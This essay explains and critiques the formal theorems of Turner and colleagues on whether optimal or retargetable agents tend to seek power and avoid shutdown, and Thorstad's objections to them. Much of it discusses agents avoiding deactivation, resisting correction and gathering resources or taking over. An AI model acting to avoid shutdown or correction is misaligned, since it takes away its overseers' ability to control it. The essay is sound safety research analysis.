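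The definition of "most" uses orbits. One quantity is at least as great as another for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make the first quantity strictly greater as make it strictly smaller.

This definition is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "most" because the inequality must hold in every orbit, including the orbits of unusual goals. It is also looser, because a tie is enough. When the door to the yard is locked, the patrol robot's six assignments split evenly, so by this definition staying on is at least as good as switching off for most assignments, and switching off is also at least as good as staying on for most.

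Each of the main results has a second part that rules out a universal tie by giving a condition under which the reverse inequality fails. This guarantees only that the count is lopsided in at least one orbit, and it can still be even in others. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same reward makes no option better than another.

Counting over the orbit replaces a choice of distribution with a choice of weights, because it gives every relabelling equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some relabellings may be more likely than others in practice, which affects what we can infer from the count about a real agent.

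### The swap at the centre of the proof

The theorems require a condition on the environment that guarantees one set of options does at least as well in the count as another. An option here is the visit distribution of a policy. A set of options B contains a copy of a set A if some way of swapping pairs of states turns every option in A into an option in B.

In the small world, the swap exchanges L1 with R1 and L2 with R2. "Stay in L1" becomes "stay in R1", and "alternate between L1 and L2" becomes "alternate between R1 and R2". Both are possible from R1, so the options at R1 contain a copy of the options at L1. The reverse isn't true, because "move to R2 and stay" would become "move to L2 and stay", which the agent can't do.

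Let best(A, r) be the highest value of any option in A under the reward function r. Suppose r favours the smaller set, A, so best(A, r) is greater than best(B, r). Apply the swap to the rewards and call the result r′. The argument has three steps.

1. An option's value is a dot product of visits and rewards, and rearranging both lists in the same way leaves a dot product unchanged. So each option in A is worth as much under r as its copy is worth under r′. All the copies are in B, so best(B, r′) is at least best(A, r).
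2. Making the same swap again turns r′ back into r. By the reasoning of step 1, best(B, r) is at least best(A, r′).
3. Putting these together, best(B, r′) ≥ best(A, r) > best(B, r) ≥ best(A, r′). So r′ favours the larger set.

Every reward function that favours A therefore has a partner in the same orbit that favours B. No two functions that favour A share a partner, because undoing the swap recovers the original, so at least as many members of the orbit favour B as favour A. The same argument works for distributions of reward functions, with averages in place of single values.

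The relabelling has to consist of swaps because of step 2. If it moved three states round in a circle, applying it twice would not restore the original rewards, and the chain of inequalities would no longer hold.

The matching goes only one way. We can see this by comparing the reward per step that an optimal agent gets from L1 and from R1, on the same scale as POWER, when γ = ½ and only L2 and R2 carry rewards.

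| Reward at L2 | Reward at R2 | Value from L1 | Value from R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The first two rows are partners and cancel out. The last two are also partners, but both favour R1 because the agent can stay in R2 but can visit L2 only every other step. Pairs like this give the larger set its majority, and the two rows of a pair can never both favour the smaller set.

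### What the propositions require

Proposition 6.6 applies this argument to the POWER of two states. It requires the options at one state to contain a copy of the options at the other. The copy can leave out options that are never the single best choice for any reward function, such as alternating between R1 and R2, because staying in the better room is always at least as good. When this condition holds, the state with more options has at least as much POWER for most distributions with bounded rewards, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. If that state also has an option that is sometimes the single best choice and has no counterpart at the other state, the reverse inequality fails for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

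So R1 has at least as much POWER as L1 for most distributions, and both have at least as much as Off. But the distributions that put L1 above Off need not be the ones that put R1 above L1, so it doesn't follow that most distributions rank all three in that order.

Proposition 6.9 is about actions. Suppose that what the agent can do after one action contains a copy of what it can do after another. Turner and colleagues then draw two conclusions, and each needs a condition of its own:

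- The action with more options leads to at least as much POWER for most bounded distributions, provided the agent can't return to the present state after taking the other action.
- It is also at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, provided that neither action leads to anything the agent could reach from the present state by doing something else there.

The second conclusion needs its condition because an optimal action has to beat every alternative. In the small world, going right might beat going left and still lose to Off. The swap must therefore leave the remaining alternatives unchanged, or it might help some third action more than it helps the right side. Here the conditions hold, and both conclusions favour going right over going left.

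Turner and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning applies to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase removes options and adds none, so optimal policies should tend not to break it straight away. People cite the result as grounds for worry, but it also gives a reason to expect some caution, because an agent that preserves its options will, as a side effect, preserve some things people value.

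The copy condition in these propositions is strict, because visit distributions record when the agent arrives as well as where. If the right side of the small world had one extra corridor, the agent would reach R1 a step later than it would reach L1. The visits would no longer match under any swap, so Proposition 6.9 would not apply, even though the right side would still give the agent more options once it got there. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries as hard to satisfy.

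### Infinitely patient agents

They avoid this by considering agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. The time such an agent takes to reach a state doesn't affect its average, so only the long-run share of time it spends in each state matters. From the start of the small world, the agent can settle into six long-run patterns: stay in L1, alternate between L1 and L2, stay in Off, stay in R1, stay in R2, or alternate between R1 and R2. Adding a corridor doesn't change this list.

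Theorem 6.13, which Turner and colleagues call their main result, compares two sets of long-run patterns. It requires that:

- one set contains a copy of the other;
- no state that appears in either set also appears in any other pattern that could be the single best choice.

Then, for most distributions, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller to contain a pattern with the highest average reward. This does not hold with the two sets swapped if the larger set has a pattern that is sometimes the single best choice and has no counterpart in the smaller.

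In the small world, the three patterns on the right contain a copy of the two on the left. The only other pattern, staying in Off, shares no state with any of them. So average-optimal agents tend to end up on the right rather than the left.

The theorem concerns where agents end up, and in general it doesn't determine the action they take first. An exception is a state where two actions lead to entirely separate sets of patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the first set tends to be average-optimal, and Proposition 6.12 implies that this action also tends to seek more POWER. Turner and colleagues think such states are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

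### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Corollary 6.14 bears most directly on survival. It needs only two states in which the agent could remain forever. Call one of them x. For most distributions, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in some other pattern as to end up remaining in x. If there is a third state in which the agent could remain forever, the reverse does not hold.

This follows from the theorem by swapping x with the other lasting state. The swap turns "remain in x" into "remain in the other state", so the set of all patterns except "remain in x" contains a copy of "remain in x". No patterns are left over, so the condition about shared states holds automatically.

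The corollary guarantees only half of each orbit, but a direct count often gives more. Suppose the agent could remain in any of n states, and a reward function gives every state a different reward. State x has the highest reward of the n in exactly 1/n of the function's permutations, and remaining in x can't be average-optimal in any of the others. With a thousand such states, remaining in x is average-optimal in at most one permutation in a thousand.

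The corollary does not imply that the agent avoids entering x. For example, a robot could stand in the centre of a room forever. The corollary implies only that most reward functions don't make it stop at that exact spot, so it may still walk across it. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave the shutdown state. To end up anywhere else, it must never enter that state. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

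"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies the result to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player round a maze. The example keeps the game's rules but drops its score, so the reward function can be anything. Suppose a ghost is just to the player's left. Going left leads to a "game over" screen, which is a terminal state, and rules out all of the thousands of long-run patterns that the other directions leave within reach. By the corollary, not going left is average-optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like Pac-Man's actual score.

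The game-over screen in this example shows the final position, so different deaths lead to different terminal states. Since the ghosts keep moving, most states where the game can stay forever are presumably other game-over screens. Under some reward functions, then, the agent avoids this death only to seek a different one. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude only that optimal policies tend to avoid dying *immediately*.

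Shutdown results depend in the same way on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the patrol robot is again locked in the lab, but can switch off with its lamp either on or out, it has two lasting ways of being off and only one of staying on. By Theorem 6.13, most reward functions then favour switching off. The standard conclusion is still plausible, because a running robot can usually change much more than whether a lamp is lit. But that is a judgement about the environment, which the modeller makes before applying the theorem.

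### Limits that the paper states

All of these results assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent always knows which state it is in, and that it chooses optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to carry over, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later dropped the restriction to finite MDPs and the assumption of optimal choice.

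Optimality matters for the definition of POWER as well as for the theorems. There is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. An appendix to the paper makes this precise with an environment where the agent has 10^(10^10) actions.

Half of the agent's actions lead to state A and the other half to state B. In state A, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In state B, one action leads to a third outcome, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. State B has at least as much POWER as state A for most distributions, because it has three outcomes rather than two. But an agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never find two of state B's outcomes, so for practical purposes it has more control in state A.

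Turner and colleagues propose a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best policy the agent knows. Suppose the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent cares only about the long run. At the start, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of ½ by this measure. One that can reach every outcome except the two hidden ones has ¾, and one that can reach all five has ⅚. An agent can therefore gain power by learning, without moving. But the main theorems use the original definition.

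The theorem is also limited by its symmetry conditions. Below a discount rate of 1, the timing of visits has to match, as the corridor example shows. At a discount rate of 1, only the long-run patterns have to match, but irregular randomness in the environment can prevent even that. If two rooms are alike except that a door in one jams slightly more often, their patterns may be nearly the same but not exact copies. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets of patterns to future work.

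The paper also only partly extends its results from infinitely patient agents to very patient ones. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at a rate of 1 also does so at rates close enough to 1. The paper has no similar result for which actions are optimal. Corollary 6.14 therefore doesn't strictly cover a real agent with a discount rate of 0.99, though it would be surprising if the conclusion failed to hold entirely.

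An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. The title of the paper is therefore not true by definition, even though a state with more POWER is by construction a good place from which to pursue goals. Turner and colleagues show this with an example in which the agent can go north or north-east. Going north leads to a state from which it can reach three lasting outcomes, and going north-east leads to a state from which it can reach only two of the three. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1, the first state has a POWER of ¾ and the second ⅔, but going north is optimal with a probability of only ⅓.

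Two times out of three, the agent can reach the best outcome either way, and going north only delays it. The extra option is valuable, but the agent needs it only one time in three. POWER averages how much the agent can get across all reward functions, whereas the chance that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is the best choice. An action that is slightly better in most cases is therefore more likely to be optimal than one that is much better in a few.

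This affects how to read "power-seeking" in the informal argument. Turner and colleagues' northern route includes a state that is more useful on average, yet most goals give the agent no reason to visit it. An agent that knows exactly what it wants will often do better to pursue it directly than to gather more options first.

### The conjecture about resources

These theorems do not require the agent to take anything from anyone. An MDP has a single agent, and other people enter only through the transition rule, as part of how the environment responds. Turner and colleagues write that they have no formal account yet of whether seeking POWER tends to take power away from other agents, or of when and why it would.

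The discussion section of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" suggests that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. This is a fair extrapolation from Corollary 6.14, provided the agent has an action that prevents shutdown and the environment meets the corollary's conditions. The paper also conjectures that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but none of its propositions establishes this. It cautions that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

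In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) drew a stronger conclusion from the same theorems. He wrote that, since most agent goals conflict with ours, the theorems suggest that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". He also predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

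The theorems never compare the agent's reward function with a person's, so they don't establish the premise that most goals conflict with ours. Using "very probably" also conflates the share of relabelled reward functions with the probability that a real system has one of them. The theorems rank pairs of actions or sets of outcomes by how often they are optimal. They don't measure how much an agent would gain by taking over the world, or how much it would have to take from others to keep its own options open. Establishing the catastrophic version of instrumental convergence that Thorstad distinguishes would require the conjecture about resources and an estimate of its scale.

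## Dropping optimality: the retargetability theorem

Real systems rarely choose optimally, so the theorems in the 2021 paper could all be true and still not apply to anything people will build. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument doesn't require an optimal agent, only a decision procedure whose choice changes in the right way when someone permutes its settings.

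Their first example reduces Pac-Man to three outcomes: a ghost kills him at once, he ends up with a cherry, or he ends up with an apple. The agent gives these outcomes utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order and picks the one with the highest utility. As with the patrol robot's three states, the agent chooses death under two of the six possible assignments and survival under the other four.

An agent that picked the outcome with the *lowest* utility would also survive in four of the six cases, because death has utility 0 in only two of them. The table shows how many of the six assignments make survival more likely than death under this and other procedures.

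| Procedure | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick with probability proportional to e^utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always pick death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only the procedure that always picks death fails to favour survival. A satisficer, which accepts any outcome worth at least 3, mostly produces ties but never makes death more likely than survival.

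### The definition and the counting proof

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. Here A contains only death, and B contains the two fruits. Let θ be a setting someone can vary, such as a utility function or the weights in a reward. Each θ gives the procedure a probability of choosing an outcome from A and a probability of choosing one from B. As with reward functions, the orbit of θ is the set of all its permuted versions.

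A procedure is *simply retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry does this for the utility maximiser.

A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* if, for each orbit, one can choose n permutations that meet three conditions:

- each permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B;
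- the new settings are all ones that the modeller allows;
- two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even from different starting settings.

Theorem 3.6 states that if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

To prove it, suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. A permutation never turns two settings into the same one, so applying one of the permutations to all k gives k different settings, all of which favour B. A second permutation gives another k settings that favour B, and by the last condition none of these is among the k that the first permutation gave. After n permutations there are nk settings that favour B.

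In the Pac-Man example, with utilities listed in the order death, cherry, apple, the utility maximiser picks death under (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping death with the cherry gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Swapping death with the apple gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These four settings are distinct and all favour survival, so n is 2.

In their 2021 proof, Turner and colleagues started from a symmetry in the environment and derived the fact that a swap redirects the optimal choice. This proof is shorter because the definition includes that fact as a premise. The hard part is showing that a given procedure satisfies it.

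Turner and Tadepalli restore the symmetry with a second theorem. It covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options and the number of options, not on which option is which. Suppose B contains n copies of A, and each swap that produces a copy leaves the other copies and the full menu of options unchanged. Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many utility functions favour B as favour A. The theorem covers every procedure in the table except the one that always picks death. It also covers an agent that samples a few options at random and takes the best, and one that picks at random from the top tenth.

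Having more options in B is not enough unless they include copies of the options in A. Suppose Pac-Man can survive but can't choose his fruit. One route gives him a 70 per cent chance of a cherry and a 30 per cent chance of an apple, and the other route reverses the odds. Survival still offers two options to death's one, but both are gambles, and neither is a copy of death, which is a certain outcome. If utilities of 10, 9 and 0 are assigned to cherry, apple and death in each of the six possible ways, a maximiser picks death in four of them, because whenever death is worth 10 or 9 the better gamble is worth at most 7.

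Nor can the theorem's notion of "most" always be used to rank more than two outcomes. A reader's comment under *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner's later post about the paper, gives a counterexample. Put in terms of probabilities, it has three outcomes and three settings:

| Setting | Outcome x | Outcome y | Outcome z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
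| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

Two of the three settings favour x over y, two favour y over z, and two favour z over x. The commenter later noted that such cycles can't arise when every quantity being compared is 0 or 1, as is the case for an agent that always picks a unique best option.

### From half to three quarters

The 2021 theorems guaranteed only that the larger set of outcomes is favoured in at least half of each orbit. An n-fold result raises that guaranteed share to n/(n + 1), with ties counted for the larger set.

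Turner and Tadepalli apply the new bound to the eight-state world, where the agent can stay forever in Off, L1, R1 or R2. Off can be swapped with each of the other three, so n is 3. Some average-optimal policy therefore avoids Off for at least three quarters of the orbit of every reward function. This confirms the direct count from the previous section and extends it to reward functions that give several states the same reward. Turner and Tadepalli also suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately, but they do not calculate the figure.

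The bound holds only for whole-number multiples, so if an agent could remain in any of three states on one side and two on the other, the theorem would still guarantee only half. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture a ratio of 3 to 2, which would give three fifths, but they do not prove the general case.

### What it means that random choice qualifies

A procedure can count as retargetable under this definition even if nobody can steer it. A procedure that picks among the three outcomes at random, regardless of its utilities, qualifies because no setting makes it favour death, so there is nothing to redirect and the definition holds trivially. A procedure that always picks the cherry qualifies for the same reason. One that always picks death fails only because its fixed choice is in the smaller set.

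In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a decision rule takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and picks death only if the number is 1. The rule is five-fold retargetable, and it uses no utilities.

The result in these cases depends on how many outcomes, or settings, fall on each side. The utility maximiser survives in two thirds of the assignments, and the random procedure survives with probability two thirds, because two of the three outcomes involve survival. As with the patrol robot's lamp, a finer description can change the result. If the modeller also recorded which of three ghosts caught Pac-Man, three of the five outcomes would be deaths, and both figures would fall to two fifths.

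The theorem is broad enough to cover less ambitious optimisers. Making an agent a satisficer, or having it choose with some randomness, does not remove the tendency towards instrumental convergence, as long as its choice depends only on expected utility.

But the same breadth weakens the link to the informal argument. Omohundro's chess robot stays on because it can't play chess when it's off, while the random procedure has no such reason. Since the theorem covers both, it can't be evidence that an agent values survival as a means to its goals. It only shows which choices are more common across the settings.

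The theorem also assumes the ability to bring about a chosen outcome. The random procedure picks a final outcome at random and then brings it about, rather than pressing buttons at random, which would probably get Pac-Man killed quickly. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. Real systems differ greatly in how many outcomes they can bring about.

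### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main example, the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, is about this ability. The player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets in a series of rooms. Points are rare, so learning algorithms get little guidance. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether training tends to produce an agent that leaves the first room. Here retargetability is a property of the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy, while power-seeking is a property of the policy.

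*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* begins with the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. A simple learner tries these actions over 100 rounds. It usually repeats the best action so far, but explores with probability ε. At the end, it commits to the action with the highest reward it has found. An appendix argues that this learner is four-fold retargetable from "down" to the other four actions.

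The rewards are fixed, so the learner needs to try an action only once to know its value. It misses the best action only if it never tries that action, which has a probability of at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰. With ε = 0.4, that is about 3 in 100,000. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 78 per cent, which guarantees little. The proof assumes this probability is close to zero, so it applies only to learners that explore enough.

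What most reward functions favour can depend on whether they reward actions or outcomes. Suppose a player has five possible first moves, and all but "down" are fatal. If the reward depends on the first move, most reward functions favour one of the four fatal moves, but if it depends on where the player ends up, most favour going down and staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and also as less useful in practice.

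To study outcomes, Turner and Tadepalli let the reward depend on the screen the player sees at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, because the rooms, inventories and scores can vary. If leaving makes n times as many screens possible as staying does, with n rounded down to a whole number, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions make a maximiser leave as make it stay. The only unproved step is that n is large, which they argue informally without counting screens. But the result applies to a perfect maximiser, which could find its policy by exhaustive search through about 5¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences of actions.

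For agents that have to learn, Turner and Tadepalli use a reward that adds up the items in the player's inventory, with one weight for each of the four kinds. Their example of a weak explorer is DQN, an algorithm published in 2015 that learns to play Atari games. It scored zero on this game in published experiments, from which they infer that it never picked up the key in the first room. The other items are all behind locked doors, so whatever the weights, DQN would get no reward for items, its training would be the same, and it would stay in the first room.

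This argument is persuasive, but it relies on a published score because Turner and Tadepalli did not themselves train DQN on the different rewards. It also assumes that the agent is rewarded only for items. A reward for climbing down the first ladder might give DQN something to learn from.

They then imagine a better explorer that can also reach the next three rooms. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with nothing or with a key. If it leaves, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. Suppose the weights are positive and all different. If training produces an agent that stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, because otherwise the agent would have fetched the sword. Swapping those two weights then produces an agent that leaves.

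This part is only semi-formal, because it assumes that the algorithm finds and takes the more valuable inventory. If it does so reliably, the swap is unnecessary, because a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone under any positive weights, and the agent would leave every time. The conclusion still holds, but it follows from exploration and positive weights, not from retargeting the agent.

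Turner and Tadepalli also expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that had recently solved the game, to be even more retargetable because it probably explores better, but they don't prove this.

Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they are speculating when they move from games to the real world. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay in a game's starting state if the agent is rewarded only for staying there, but only a very capable algorithm will learn to reach the end of the game if the reward is moved there. They infer that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore produce agents that seek power over the world for most reward functions. They assume that training gives an agent internal goals and that different rewards would give it different goals, but the theorem establishes neither assumption.

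In a later post, Turner says the 2021 paper makes a serious mistake by treating reward as what a trained agent tries to obtain, and that the 2022 paper makes the same mistake to a lesser extent. He calls optimal policies a "red herring for alignment". He still prefers the 2022 paper for explaining the risk to other machine learning researchers, because it could apply to realistic agents and training processes.

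### Rewards that depend on a few features

The inventory reward is more realistic than one that assigns a separate number to every screen, because designers usually reward a few features, such as items collected or points scored. It also has far fewer permutations. Four weights have at most 24, while separate rewards for ten screens have more than 3.6 million.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the guaranteed ratio for a perfect maximiser falls from the very large ratio between the two sets of screens to 3, because the key's weight can be swapped only with the weights of the sword, the torch and the amulet. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* states this result for all possible weights, but a central step in the proof covers only positive weights.

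A single reward function can stop the theorem from applying to a learning algorithm. If all four weights are zero, permuting them changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member. Training without reward tends to produce an agent that stays in the first room. The theorem requires every orbit to favour leaving that room, so the training process is not retargetable if the modeller allows all-zero weights. Turner and Tadepalli therefore exclude them when they discuss learning algorithms.

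In the three-outcome version of Pac-Man, the choice of features can remove or reverse the majority for survival. If the reward depends only on whether he is alive or dead, there are two numbers to assign, and the orbit splits evenly between survival and death. If the reward counts fruit and both weights are negative, say −1 for a cherry and −2 for an apple, then death is best because it scores 0. Both weights are still negative after they are swapped, so the whole orbit favours death.

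The choice of features can also strengthen the tendency towards survival. When the modeller treats three kinds of death and two fruits as five separate outcomes, most reward assignments favour death. If the reward depends only on whether the result is death, a cherry or an apple, the three deaths count as one outcome, and survival again has two outcomes to death's one.

The same issue arises when the designer would consider only some of the possible reward functions. Suppose the patrol robot's owner would use only those that give the highest reward to being off. A swap that made the robot stay on would produce a reward function outside this set, so the robot would not be retargetable away from switching off and the theorem would not apply.

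## What a count of permuted reward functions says about a real agent

An orbit count gives every relabelling of a goal the same weight, but people don't choose a robot's goal by shuffling rewards among its states. Critics of the theorems mostly accept the proofs but doubt that what holds for most relabellings is a reason to expect anything of a system that people actually build. Alexander Turner, the lead author on both papers, has come to share some of these doubts.

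### A log of past actions

The count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, as the patrol robot's lamp showed. In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner quotes a forum commenter called ofer, who imagined a student who describes every action she takes in a blog that nobody reads. If the modeller counts the blog as part of the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, so the environment becomes a tree. If every state also offers the same number of actions, all the branches have the same shape. With independent, identically distributed rewards, every move then leads to the same POWER, although the student's real situation hasn't changed.

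The effect depends on what the log records. Suppose the patrol robot first decides whether to switch off. If it stays on, it chooses between the lab and the yard ten times, then remains in the place it chose last. For a very patient robot, only the reward of the final state matters. The table assumes that all the final states have different rewards.

| What the state records | Final states if on | Final states if off | Share of orbit favouring staying on |
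|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| Location and a log that ends at shutdown | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Location and a log that continues after shutdown | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50% |

An ordinary log therefore strengthens the case for staying on. The options are equal only if the log keeps recording the robot's choices after the robot has lost all influence over the world. Turner made this point in the forum discussion by comparing the log to a security camera, whose recordings a dead robot can no longer affect. ofer accepted that POWER is generally associated with keeping influence in environments where an agent can lose it.

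Turner, writing as TurnTrout, gives a more general answer in *MDPs are not subjective*. He once agreed that the results depended on subjective modelling choices, but he now thinks that the agent's design determines the right model. A trained policy takes in an observation, such as a game screen, and outputs an action. The encodings of observations and actions, together with the environment's responses, determine the MDP, provided that each observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. Someone who says that Pac-Man's death is really 5 googolplex different states is making a factual claim about the encoding, and for ordinary game screens the claim is false. The claim also implies that one could write reward functions that distinguish all those deaths. The encoding determines which reward functions can be expressed, and therefore which ones belong in the count.

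This is a good reply to the charge that a theorist can get any answer she likes, because the system's builder chooses the encoding. The reply has a drawback, though, because some real encodings do contain a log. In one of ofer's examples, a sales chatbot's state is all the text written so far, including anything it sends after the customer has closed the window. Turner agreed that POWER is then equal everywhere and concluded that there is no instrumental convergence in that setting.

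The example changed neither of their minds. A chatbot rewarded for making money might earn the most by hacking the customer's computer and stopping anyone from interfering, and ofer thought that any useful account of instrumental convergence should cover this. Turner replied that the example involves one reward function, not most of them. Most ways of assigning numbers to long texts reward arbitrary strings of characters, so they favour no particular kind of behaviour. He is right about the count, but an even count does little to show that the chatbot is safe. Its owner would reward sales, and her customers would be affected by the incentives of that one goal.

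As a remedy, ofer proposed weighting each goal by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues it, with simpler goals counting for more. Turner granted that the goals people give to machines are highly structured, and he expected instrumental convergence to reappear among them, at least roughly. For example, a reward function that ignores the log produces the same behaviour as it did before the modeller added the log. But permuting that function across all the states usually gives one that does depend on the log. Anyone who restricts the count to structured goals therefore gives up the equal weighting of permutations and needs another argument for how common each goal will be.

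### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the sensitivity to states to pose a dilemma. He replaces the single shutdown state in the 2021 paper's small world with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. Each state corresponds to an internal process, such as counting sheep, and the agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of each room's options, and the 2021 theorem then favours Dreamland over either room.

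When an agent can end in one shutdown state or two states where it survives, and all the rewards differ, survival is best in 2/3 of the permutations, as it was for the patrol robot. If four Dreamland states replace shutdown, four of the six outcomes are harmless, so the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 4/6, or 2/3, of the permutations. Most permutations now favour a harmless outcome, although the agent is as harmless in Dreamland as it was when switched off.

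A defender of the theorem can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. Thorstad argues that the threat then wouldn't last, because designers could remove it by telling their agents about Dreamland. Alternatively, the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this response. If the four states must share one reward, there are again only three numbers to assign, and survival returns to 2/3. However, this response appeals to how agents actually evaluate states, and the argument from shutdown to survival relied on not having to do that.

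Turner's googolplex reply commits him to accepting the reversed count. He writes that if Pac-Man's death consisted of a googolplex of distinguishable states, optimal policies would tend to die at once. The same must hold for Dreamland if its states are distinct in the agent's encoding. But Dreamland wouldn't necessarily make anyone safer. Suppose the owner wants the yard guarded, so she gives a reward of 1 for being in the yard and 0 for everything else. Every state in Dreamland is then worth 0, and the robot will stay out of it whether it has four states or four million. Entering Dreamland is optimal for most of the goals in the orbit, but not for the goals people would want the robot to have.

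This lets the defender answer the charge that the threat is easy to fix, but only by reasoning about a particular goal. The robot stays on because it can't guard the yard from Dreamland. That is Omohundro's original argument, which doesn't require counting permuted reward functions.

Another reply is to keep the count but dispute that Dreamland has more outcomes than the outside world. A robot that is free to roam can also count sheep. If it can do outside whatever it could do in Dreamland, there are six outcomes outside, the original two plus copies of Dreamland's four, and four inside. The highest reward then falls outside in 6/10 of the permutations, and enlarging Dreamland never reverses the majority as long as the outside world has room for a copy. That is plausible if Dreamland runs on an ordinary computer, since a free agent could use a similar one. But this is again a judgement about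 the physical world and the agent's encoding, and it doesn't explain why the majority should predict anything.

### Whether the agent could easily have had other values

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad considers two ways to read a claim about most permutations. The first is that it describes how a particular agent reasons. An agent has no reason to consult permutations of its values, however, because it acts on the values it has, and its probabilities already cover any uncertainty about what is valuable. The claim might instead mean that designers or training could easily have produced an agent with permuted values, so anyone who trains many agents should expect many of them to avoid shutdown. This second reading is the one that would support a prediction, and Thorstad attacks it in a later paper under the name "motivational inertness".

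His example is an agent in the eight-state world that assigns 3 to Off, 2 to each left-hand room, 1 to each right-hand room and 0 to the start and the two halls. It prefers to shut down. Swapping the values of Off and one of the right-hand rooms would make it go right instead. The whole orbit contains 1,680 distinct arrangements of these eight values. For an agent that cares only about the long run, shutdown is the single best outcome in 321 of them and ties for best in 149. The remaining 1,210, about 72 per cent, favour avoiding shutdown because something else is strictly better.

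Thorstad denies that this agent is lucky to want to shut down. He compares it with a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values the outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make that person a robber. If we add blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime, up from one of two. But thinking of more crimes doesn't make the person more likely to be a criminal. The person's values came from upbringing and moral learning, not from a random choice among the permutations, and Thorstad expects that training won't give a highly intelligent machine its values at random either.

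Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some relabellings are likelier than others, but the point deserves more prominence. In the eight-state example, shutdown-favouring arrangements would become the likelier result if training made each of them only about four times as likely as each arrangement that opposes shutdown. To overcome a ratio of a million to one, training would have to favour them far more strongly, but estimates of that size come from dividing the world into finer states, which doesn't make training any less accurate.

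The best defence of the theorem is that if most arrangements of values favour staying on, a designer has to do something to make an agent willing to shut down. Thorstad grants a version of this when he writes that the most we can learn from a designer-neutral theorem is that people should use some judgement in designing agents. Whether they will succeed depends on training methods, which the theorem doesn't model.

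Thorstad's optimism about training is less well supported than his objection. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a system can understand an instruction without taking it to a murderous extreme, which older discussions of badly specified goals often overlooked. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system will do when it has the means to act. Thorstad's 2024 paper itself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and a system needs both to be safe.

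The analogy also compares a case we know well with one we don't. Billions of people have lived, so we know a good deal about how people turn out, but we have no such record for superintelligent machines. The fact that decent people are not merely lucky therefore doesn't settle how lucky a designer would need to be. Thorstad has shown that we can't get that probability from the count, but he doesn't provide it himself.

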